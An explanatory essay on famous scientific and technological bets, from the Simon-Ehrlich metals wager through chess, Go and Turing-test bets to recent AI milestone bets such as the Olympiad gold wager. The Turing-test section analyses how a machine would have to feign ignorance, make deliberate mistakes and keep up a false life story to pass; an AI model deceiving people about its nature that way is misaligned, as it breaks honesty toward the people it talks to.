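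In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the bet as a financial contract in which Simon profits if the metals lose value. They simulated price changes to estimate what would happen if the two men repeated the bet many times. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post about their paper, they also found that Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s with a broader basket of materials, but he might have lost a few hundred dollars less.

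Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who wrote the Human Progress article, measured prices in hours of work by dividing the price of the basket by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. On this measure, a metal becomes cheaper if wages rise faster than its price. They then applied the contract's war clause and dropped every bet that ended while the United States was at war.

| Rerun | Bets | Simon wins |
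|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, inflation-adjusted prices | 99 ten-year periods | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, inflation-adjusted prices | 84 periods of 25 years | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated repeats | 37% |
| Our World in Data, each metal separately | Decades since 1900 | About half |
| Human Progress, hours of work | 110 ten-year periods | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, hours of work, no war years | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |

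The first figure rests on less evidence than 99 independent bets would provide, because the bets overlap. Bets starting in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine of their ten years. A century contains only ten separate decades, and Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon won five of them. Ten results are too few to distinguish a 60% chance of winning from a 50% one.

The last figure depends on what counts as a war. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, but Pooley and Tupy also count Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. Their definition removes 37 bets, and their percentages imply that Ehrlich would have won about three-quarters of those.

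Over the whole period, the main disagreement is about what to compare metal prices with. Human Progress calculates that the basket cost about 30 times as many dollars in 2019 as in 1900. US consumer prices rose by about the same factor, so the inflation-adjusted price hardly changed. Blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold, so the hours a worker needed to work to buy the basket fell by 87%.

Simon was lucky in his decade. The bet began after metal prices had risen sharply in the 1970s, and recessions then pushed them down. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. But the longer record does not fit Ehrlich's theory, which implies that prices should rise as metals run out. Our World in Data reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, at roughly the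 same real prices.

Flat prices support Simon's claim that materials would not cost more in the long run, but not his stronger claim that shortages eventually make them cheaper than before. These metals became cheaper only when priced in hours of work, and wages have risen for many reasons besides the supply of metals. Simon also lost a later bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He paid after one year because he expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, and it did.

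### How much evidence a result provides

The result of a bet favours one theory over another only if the two theories gave that result different chances. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows by how much:

odds on Simon's theory after the bet = odds before × (chance of the result if Simon is right ÷ chance of the result if Ehrlich is right).

Suppose the basket had a 60% chance of becoming cheaper within ten years if Simon's theory was right, and a 30% chance if Ehrlich's was. The price fall then doubles the odds on Simon's theory. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now put the chance that Simon is right at two in three, which is a real change but far short of proof. If the chance of a fall under Ehrlich's theory had been only 3%, the same result would have multiplied the odds by 20.

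Neither man published such figures, and their theories did not imply any. Simon expected temporary price rises but did not say how long they could last. Ehrlich expected prices to rise as resources ran out, but he could not derive the 1990 price of tin from that. A bet tests a theory only as far as the theory fixes the odds of the proxy, and both theories left those odds vague. The amount of money at stake does not appear in the formula.

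### The rematch

After winning, Simon offered to raise the stakes to $20,000 and let Ehrlich choose the resources and dates again. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider instead offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reproduces their list, which includes more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, less cropland and firewood per person, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

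Simon refused all 15 because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. He compared the offer to a dispute about whether Olympic athletes would improve, in which his opponents would bet only on the weather or the state of the track. *In a world in flux, how do we know* (Bangor Daily News, 2013) recounts that he suggested replacing a measure of the ozone layer with deaths from skin cancer. He also proposed betting on life expectancy, food prices and calorie intake. In an essay from the Cato Institute, he extended his offer to every measure of material welfare, in any community and any future year.

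Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out what would have happened if Simon had accepted. The economist Bryan Caplan reports their results in *Truth Serum*. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call, and Simon would have owed a net $10,000. With the most recent data available to the three researchers, the score was nine to three, again with three undecided. Deaths from AIDS, for example, rose until 2004 as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted but later fell steeply.

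Simon would have won nearly all the bets he preferred. Between 1994 and 2004, life expectancy at birth rose by 2.6 years, to 68.7, and food supply and fish consumption per person grew. He would have lost only the bet on skin cancer. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely validated Simon's optimism, but this conclusion depends on accepting his choice of measures.

Each man had proposed bets that he could expect to win even if the other's theory was true. Simon had no reason to think that carbon dioxide would stop rising within ten years, since economic growth was producing it. Ehrlich could expect life expectancy to keep rising for a while before environmental damage took effect. He had already compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. Most of these results were about equally likely under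 both theories, so by Bayes' rule the bets would have done little to decide between them. The *Bangor Daily News* article notes that both men could have been right, with the environment deteriorating as Ehrlich predicted while people's lives improved as Simon predicted.

The choice of measures also shifted the risk. *Care to Wager Again?* points out that Simon let his opponents choose the materials and the period in 1980, but Ehrlich and Schneider chose everything themselves in 1995. Caplan argues that refusing a bet proves little, because anyone can propose terms so one-sided that no sensible opponent would accept them.

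Ehrlich changed his mind about part of his theory. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) reports that he told its author, a friend of thirty years, that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets could drive down commodity prices. The article argues that he was still right about the larger question, because clean air, a stable climate and biodiversity have no market price that would show they are becoming scarce. This is a good reason not to treat metal prices as a measure of the whole environment, but it does not support Ehrlich's original claim about minerals, which do have prices.

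### Bets on the shape and temperature of the Earth

Alfred Russel Wallace's 1870 bet had none of these problems, because the rival theories made incompatible predictions about one observation. He bet against John Hampden, the flat-Earther who had put up £500. On a straight stretch of the Old Bedford River in Norfolk, Wallace set up two markers at the same height above the water, about 5 and 10 kilometres from a telescope at that height. If the water was flat, the markers would line up. If it followed the curve of the Earth, the nearer marker would stand about 2 metres above a straight line from the telescope to the farther one, or slightly less after allowing for how air bends light.

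The nearer marker appeared higher, and the referee awarded Wallace the money. But William Carpenter, a fellow flat-Earther there on Hampden's behalf, looked through the telescope and declared that the water was flat. Wallace's test was excellent, but Hampden never accepted the result. For some fifteen years he threatened Wallace and sent Wallace's neighbours and colleagues abusive letters and pamphlets about him. He also went to prison for libel. In 1876 Hampden won a lawsuit to recover his £500. The court held that the bet was void under English gambling law and that he had demanded his stake back before the man holding it paid Wallace. The ruling did not concern the shape of the Earth.

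James Annan, a British climate scientist, had a similar problem with payment. In 2005 he bet $10,000 against two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, who thought the sun largely controls the Earth's temperature and expected the sun to become less active. They bet that the world would be cooler on average in 2012–2017 than in 1998–2003. Six-year averages smooth out much of the variation between individual years, and the two theories predicted opposite results. The sun did become less active, but the world became warmer. Annan won, and the physicists did not pay.

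Annan lost a bet on the same theory when he chose a less suitable proxy. In 2007 he bet the astrophysicist David Whitehouse £100 that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, would report a new record for annual global temperature by the end of 2011. The existing record was from 1998, when a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, had raised temperatures worldwide. Greenhouse warming adds only about 0.02 °C a year, while an El Niño can add 0.1 °C or more, so even if the theory of warming was correct, there was a real chance that four years would pass without a record. In January 2012 the BBC programme that had arranged the bet declared Whitehouse the winner. Two months later the Met Office published revised temperatures in which 2010 was warmer than 1998.

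Annan and Richard Lindzen, a climate scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could not agree on odds. *Reason* had reported in 2004 that Lindzen was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. According to Annan, Lindzen then wanted odds of 50:1. At those odds, Lindzen would have expected to profit if he thought the chance of cooling was above 2%. Lindzen says he asked for 2:1 against a rise of more than 0.4 °C. If Annan's account is right, Lindzen's willingness to bet on cooling was no evidence that he expected it.

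A bettor can even win without backing a theory. The climate economist Chris Hope bet two climate sceptics, Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge, £1,000 each that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. In 2011 he hedged by betting with Annan, who would pay him £3,333 if 2015 was cooler and receive £666 if it was warmer. The sceptics' odds implied a 50% chance that 2015 would be warmer, while Annan's implied 83%. Because of this difference, Hope stood to gain about £1,333 whichever way the temperature went. 2015 was warmer, and he collected.

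### Genes and consciousness

In 2000, the computational biologist Ewan Birney organised GeneSweep, a betting pool on the number of genes in the human genome. Only genes that carry instructions for making a protein counted. An entry cost $1 in 2000, $5 in 2001 and $20 in 2002, so people who waited for better data paid more. Entries ranged from 25,947 to more than 150,000. Many biologists had assumed that humans need far more genes than simpler animals, and textbooks in the 1990s often gave a figure of 100,000.

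When the pool closed in 2003, the best available count of human genes was below 25,000, lower than every entry. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle won with the lowest guess. Later counts have fallen to about 20,000, so even her entry was almost 30% too high. The winner of such a pool only has to be less wrong than everyone else. The entries as a group were stronger evidence than Rowen's win, since they showed that experts had overestimated the number of human genes.

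In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity responsible for consciousness. Koch conceded in June 2023 at a conference in New York, where researchers presented a large experiment that tested two leading theories against each other. Integrated information theory, which Koch favours, places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain and predicts that activity there stays synchronised for as long as a person sees an image. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts that the front of the brain broadcasts information about the image in a burst when it appears and again when it disappears. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation and mostly did not find the second burst.

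Chalmers is best known for arguing that even a complete account of the brain would not explain why its activity comes with any experience at all. He calls this the hard problem. The bet did not test that argument. Chalmers accepts that some pattern of brain activity accompanies consciousness, so he could have lost the bet without giving up his argument. His win did not show that the hard problem is real either, because neuroscientists who think it is a confusion could also have expected the search to take more than 25 years. Koch offered to repeat the bet for 2048, and Chalmers accepted.

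### Bets on proofs

Mathematical bets can end with certainty, but a bettor can also lose because the deadline passes before the question is settled. In 1975 the computer scientist Michael Sipser bet Leonard Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would prove P ≠ NP by the end of the century. This is the conjecture that computers cannot efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. No proof appeared, and in 2000 Sipser sent Adleman a gold coin. The problem was still open in December 2026.

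Like the physicists who bet on supersymmetry, Sipser combined a claim about what is true with a claim about when someone would establish it. Suppose he was 95% sure that P ≠ NP and thought that, if so, there was a 60% chance of a proof by 2000. There was then a 38% chance that P ≠ NP was true but still unproven at the deadline, and a 5% chance that it was false. After losing, he should still have been 88% sure (0.38/0.43) that P ≠ NP, because the deadline mostly tested how difficult the proof would be.

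Peter Sarnak and Noga Alon made a bet in the late 1980s that took more than three decades to settle. The two mathematicians disagreed about networks in which every point has the same number of links, *d*. Some of these are so well connected that information spreads through them about as quickly as it can with that many links. Mathematicians identify them by calculating numbers called eigenvalues from the table of which points are linked. The largest eigenvalue is always *d*. A network is optimal, or "Ramanujan", if none of the others is further from zero than 2√(*d* − 1).

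Sarnak had helped to construct such networks using advanced number theory and thought that they were very rare. Alon thought that almost every large network with *d* links per node would qualify, even if its links were random. In December 2024 Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau proved that about 69% do. They showed that in a large random network, the highest eigenvalue after *d* has about an 83% chance of staying within the limit, and so does the lowest. The two are almost independent, so the chance that both stay within it is 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69%. The proof refuted Alon's conjecture, but he would still have won the bet under GeneSweep's rule that the nearest guess wins.

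## How did the early bets on machine ability turn out?

In the best-known early bets on machine ability, the optimists mostly lost because machines did what the optimists had predicted only after the deadline. Sipser likewise lost his bet on P ≠ NP when its deadline passed without a proof.

### Chess and Go

In August 1968 David Levy, the 23-year-old chess champion of Scotland, went to an AI conference in Edinburgh. At a party there he won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of the field. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy admitted he was not strong enough to beat Levy but thought a computer program would be within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet.

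Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess*. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, Davis, later bet against him too, and the total reached £1,250.

Until 1977 Levy thought no program was good enough to be worth a formal match. Then Chess 4.5 began to do well, and he decided it was time to "defend the human race against the coming invasion", as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him. In August 1978, in Toronto, he played its successor, Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe and was the strongest program of the day. He won by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*, but lost one game.

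Three of Levy's four opponents paid promptly. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reproduces a February 1979 letter in which Levy complained that the fourth, Kozdrowicki, had not paid despite several phone calls and letters.

Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984 by beating the program Cray Blitz. He then offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him. Deep Thought did so in 1989 by four games to nil, 21 years after McCarthy had predicted that it would take ten. Levy had correctly written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He had also written that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

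Levy made two smaller bets on a chess ending in which one side has a rook and a pawn and the other only a rook. In 1974 he bet a team of programmers $100 that they could not make a computer play it correctly for both sides within a year. They paid him the next year and admitted that the task was so hard they had not started. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and lost about a year later.

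The computer scientist Ken Thompson had told Levy why this might happen. Chess programs of the time looked a certain number of moves ahead, and this ending takes more moves than they could look ahead. Thompson realised that a computer could work out the correct result for every possible position in advance and look up the answer. Levy dismissed the idea. He knew the ending very well and was right that existing programs could not play it, but he had not allowed for a different kind of program.

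Programs for the board game Go also overtook John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who had bet against them, after a similar change of method. Amateur Go ranks improve from high kyu numbers down to 1-kyu, and then from 1-dan upwards. In 1997, when the best programs were around 1-kyu, the programmer Darren Cook surveyed people on when a 1-dan program would appear. Tromp, a 1-kyu player, wondered whether the respondents would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. He wrote that he "would happily bet that I won't be beaten in a 10 game match" before 2011, and Cook accepted.

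Tromp and Cook held the match in London in the last four days of December 2010. The terms, set thirteen years earlier, allowed Cook to use any hardware he could bring to the site, and the two men had to decide what that meant. computer-go.info, the match's website, records that they discussed a $5,000 limit on the equipment. They agreed that Cook would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could connect to a more powerful one over the internet for the rest. They also cut the match to seven games. Cook ran the program Many Faces of Go on a laptop, and Tromp won 4–0. The British Go Association's *London Open 2010* reports that Tromp thought the games had been closer than the score. He would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose within a couple of years.

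Just over a year later, in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to another program, Zen. Two months after that, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, after starting with four extra stones on the board (American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012)). In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without a handicap.

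Until 2006, the best Go algorithms could not make much use of faster computers. Researchers then developed Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. A faster computer can play out more games, so Go programs began to improve with each generation of hardware. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that the program Zen rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on KGS, a Go server.

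Tromp's win did not show that the people in Cook's survey had been too optimistic. They had predicted when a 1-dan program would appear, but Tromp was 2-dan by 2010, so a 1-dan program could have existed and still lost to him. Zen already had a 3-dan rating on KGS, where ranks are slightly easier to earn than in Europe, but its author did not enter it in the match. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced the rematch and noted that nobody had formally settled the original question.

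### Two bets about methods

Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, who both worked at Bell Labs, disagreed about how machines should learn. Jackel's group worked on neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Backpropagation trains these networks by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines, which learn only a single layer of connections but have a much better mathematical theory.

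In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, each for a dinner. Geoffrey Hinton describes them in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big neural networks work well on large data sets, with clear conditions and mathematical bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, but added that he would still win if he worked it out himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

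According to Hinton, both men were wrong. No such theory had appeared by 2000, so Jackel owed Vapnik a dinner, and people were still using neural networks in 2005, so Vapnik owed Jackel one.

The second bet was closer than it now looks. Hinton recalls that by the late 1990s most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation, although psychologists still used it in their models and companies used it to detect credit card fraud. Vapnik had correctly predicted what most of his colleagues would do, but he lost because he bet that "nobody" would use the networks, and a few people still did. Hawking had similarly lost to a single contrived example because he bet on "never".

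Both men had also assumed that the future of neural networks depended on theory. Hinton argues that the real obstacles were practical, because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. Once researchers had enough computing power and data, neural networks became the dominant approach in the field without the explanation that Jackel had expected. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes a talk in which Vapnik was still criticising the approach as ad hoc. His criticism was consistent with the success of neural networks, since a method can work before anyone understands why.

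Jitendra Malik and Alexei Efros, two computer vision researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, bet on whether machines could learn to see without human labels. Malik had just helped develop R-CNN, a method for finding and naming the objects in a photograph. Its developers first trained a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled by people, and trained it further on the smaller PASCAL VOC benchmark. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) report in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 version of that benchmark, more than 30% better than the previous best.

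Efros was surprised that ImageNet helped at all, since its labels were so different from PASCAL's. He wondered whether the network had benefited from the labels or just from training on more pictures. On September 23, 2014, he and Malik bet on whether a method would match or beat R-CNN on PASCAL within a year "without the use of any extra, human annotations", such as ImageNet's labels, in the first stage of training. If one did, Malik would buy Efros "one (1) gelato (two scoops: one chocolate, one vanilla)".

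No method did, so Malik did not have to buy the gelato. Efros says in his talk *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!* (2023) that "of course" he lost. But at a conference in late 2015, researchers presented the first four papers on what became known as self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data itself. In one of them, Efros and two colleagues trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches cut from the same photograph, which is hard to do without learning something about what objects look like. This training improved detection, though not to the level of R-CNN. By the end of 2019, networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures could beat those trained on ImageNet's labels at detecting objects in PASCAL.

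The gelato bet was a fair test of Efros's question, because the two sides differed only in their use of labels. Its weakness was the one-year deadline, which was long enough to show that nobody had a method ready but too short for researchers to find out whether one could exist.

### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002, Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the first bet on the Long Bets site, sets out their positions at length. If Kapor is right, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online; otherwise it goes to Kurzweil's own foundation.

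Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human life, and that people learn much of what they know about it from having a body, emotions and physical surroundings. He thought a machine without these would lack the experience to fool a clever judge determined to expose it. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge by reading, but Kapor replied that most human knowledge is tacit. He said people cannot fully put into words what they know about the physical world or their own feelings, so a machine would not find it in books. He also noted that companies in the 1980s had promised "expert systems" that would match human specialists, but the programs proved useful only in narrow areas.

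Kurzweil agreed that the test was hard. He thought no set of simple tricks could pass it, so a machine that did would have fully human-level intelligence. His case for 2029 rested on trends in hardware and brain science. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 operations per connection per second), and he expected ordinary chips to reach that before 2020. Researchers had already worked out how about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions function, and within 20 to 25 years he expected them to send scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries. Engineers could then copy the brain's methods in a machine, which would educate itself by reading everything that people had written.

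Today's language models fit neither argument well. They learn largely from text, as Kurzweil predicted, and they can discuss physical and emotional experience much better than Kapor thought a reader of books could. But their developers did not build them by scanning brains and copying them region by region. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but wrong in much of his reasoning. A win for Kapor would not show that knowledge of human life has to come from a body, since a machine could fail the test for other reasons.

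### The rules

Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil's rules fill in these details:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent their views, each take a seat on a committee. They choose a third member who holds a middle position, or the Long Now Foundation does so if they cannot agree.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
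3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. The candidates may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. To pass this first test, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass this second test, the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

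The computer has to pass both tests. Judges and foils must be people without implants or genetic enhancements, and they may not use a computer to make themselves more intelligent. Kurzweil, Kapor or the third committee member can call a session before 2029 if they pay for it, and there will be a final one in 2029.

The ranking makes the test stricter than it may appear. Suppose a computer imitated people so well that the judges could only guess. If each judge ranked the four candidates at random and called only the lowest one a machine, the computer would pass the first test about 84% of the time. But the computer, or a human in its place, would pass both tests only about 56% of the time (9/16), because it would also have to rank at least as high as two of the three people.

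A session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide. With random guessing in three independent trials, the computer would pass at least one about 92% of the time but all three only about 18% of the time.

### Turing tests so far

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. It had convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil would have gained from accepting the claim, but he found the chatbot lacking and published his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

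In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported a stronger result. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a language model at the same time, then chose which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

This experiment met Turing's loose description of the test, but not the conditions of the bet. The conversations lasted five minutes, whereas Kurzweil's rules give a judge two hours with each candidate. Jones and Bergen recruited students and paid online volunteers as judges, but the bet's committee can choose judges who know the weaknesses of language models. The model also had to beat only one person at a time.

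The 73% figure suggests that the judges were not very good. Anyone who guessed at random would have picked the model only half the time, as a trader points out in the comments on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The participants could evidently detect some difference between the model and the people, but they mistook the model's style for the more human one. Judges who knew this could reverse their choices. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass as human in a short chat with ordinary people, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for two hours with an expert.

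### Can a machine be too clever to pass?

A judge can identify the machine by getting it to do something no person could, such as answer detailed questions on law, chemistry and medieval poetry within seconds of each other, even without finding anything it cannot do. To pass, a model would need to claim ignorance, make plausible mistakes, reply slowly and keep up a false life story for two hours. One trader on Manifold argues that no company will train an AI to lie to that extent, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules.

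Kurzweil had foreseen part of this problem. He wrote in 2002 that the machine's task was somewhat harder than the foils' because it would need a fictional history, while they could use their own. He also predicted that machines would "soar past" human intelligence once they reached it. If so, the best machine might never naturally seem human, and someone would have to build one to act less capable than it was.

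Kurzweil wrote the rules, so this objection does not make the terms unfair to him, but it does change what the result would mean. The same trader notes that Kapor always argued about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, and that intelligence alone was never going to be enough. To pass, a machine would need both human-level conversation and a talent for deception, so it could fail just because it lacked that talent or because its developers had chosen not to train it to deceive. A win for Kapor would therefore be much weaker evidence about machine intelligence than a win for Kurzweil.

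Either man could also concede without a test. Kapor might decide that machines had become intelligent enough even if none had been trained to pretend to be human, or Kurzweil might accept that nobody would build a machine to do that.

Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil, but by different margins. In July 2025, he had a 60% chance on Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the foundation announces a winner. On October 30, 2025, Metaculus forecasters still gave him an 85% chance. On a separate question about when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges trying to expose it, their median was May 10, 2029, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would not happen until after October 2033. That implies a 50% to 75% chance by the end of 2029, well below the 85% for the bet, even though the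 bet's two-hour interviews with judges the committee chooses could be just as demanding.

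## Who won the bets on AI milestones made since 2021?

Doubters have lost the best-known bets made since 2021, whereas optimists lost most of the early bets on machine ability. Three of the recent bets ended when the doubter conceded, two of them with years still to run. In a fourth, on university exams, the doubter said within three months that he would probably lose.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

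At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), secondary-school students try to solve three hard problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, and the score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 contest, was debating the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects it to wipe out humanity. They wanted an event whose probability they clearly disagreed about, and the Olympiad was the best one they could find.

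In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked no money, only what Christiano called a "bit of epistemic credit". Both men thought this unlikely, while play-money traders on Manifold gave it much higher odds. Soon after a market opened there, one trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%.

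Christiano had started with lower probabilities and raised them after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Some Olympiad problems are nearly mechanical, and in some years four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. An AI would also have four contests to try and might get lucky in one. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest thought his probability for gold was still too low. The commenter said a program built for certain kinds of problem might have scored 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

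Christiano said in advance how much losing would change his mind, which Simon and Ehrlich never did for their bet on metals. If he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap to AI far beyond human ability, from 30% to 50%. A silver medal would change neither figure. He cautioned against reading too much into the result because he had never worked on automated theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in the field. A sudden advance there would therefore reveal little about fields where many companies compete.

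In July 2024 Google's AI systems solved four of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A company had to finish its system before July 15, 2025, and could not adjust it after seeing the problems or report the best of many attempts. The system had to keep to the contest's time limits and would get no partial credit.

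The deadline was also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken in 2021 of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest. Under Yudkowsky's wording, a company could have spent the autumn working on the July problems. Christiano said he would have given that version 10%. He thought it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on such an attempt, but in that case the two had not been predicting the same event.

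On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Google announced the same result for one of its own models. Christiano confirmed that month that the event in the bet had happened, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes".

Before the contest, he had explained why his estimate had been low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had kept his final figure down. But the main reason was that public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected in 2021. He had also worried that a specialised theorem prover would win in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.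 The sixth problem in 2025 was one of those, and neither model solved it, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen that year, though the one he had given 8% did.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals were a poor test of whether AI had gained new abilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 the five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Solving the first five therefore required no new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because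 each produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission.

This argument compares the models with those of a few months earlier, but Christiano's estimate dated from 2021. A result that was only minor news to someone who had followed the field until June 2025 could still be a major surprise relative to that estimate. Even after Christiano had posted his rules, Manifold traders put the chance of gold at only 45%, although some of their doubt may have been about the rules. Epoch AI's ratings do suggest that Yudkowsky had some luck. If there had been the usual two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four problems, although the threshold for gold might also have been lower.

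### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, to raise the alarm. Two AI researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by a set deadline. Takers could choose a deadline of January 1, 2026, at even odds, or January 1, 2030, at 3:1 odds in the researchers' favour.

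Matthew Barnett later went back through the list and explained where he thought each prediction had gone wrong.

| Milestone | What it required | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | More than 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would easily pass the threshold |
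| MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| APPS, a programming benchmark | Above 80% of competition-level problems right at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass all its tests |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A dishwashing robot | Wash, unload and stack dishes at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | He still thought this prediction was right |
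| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500, which made sense only if he thought it more than 75% likely that at least two milestones would be reached by then.

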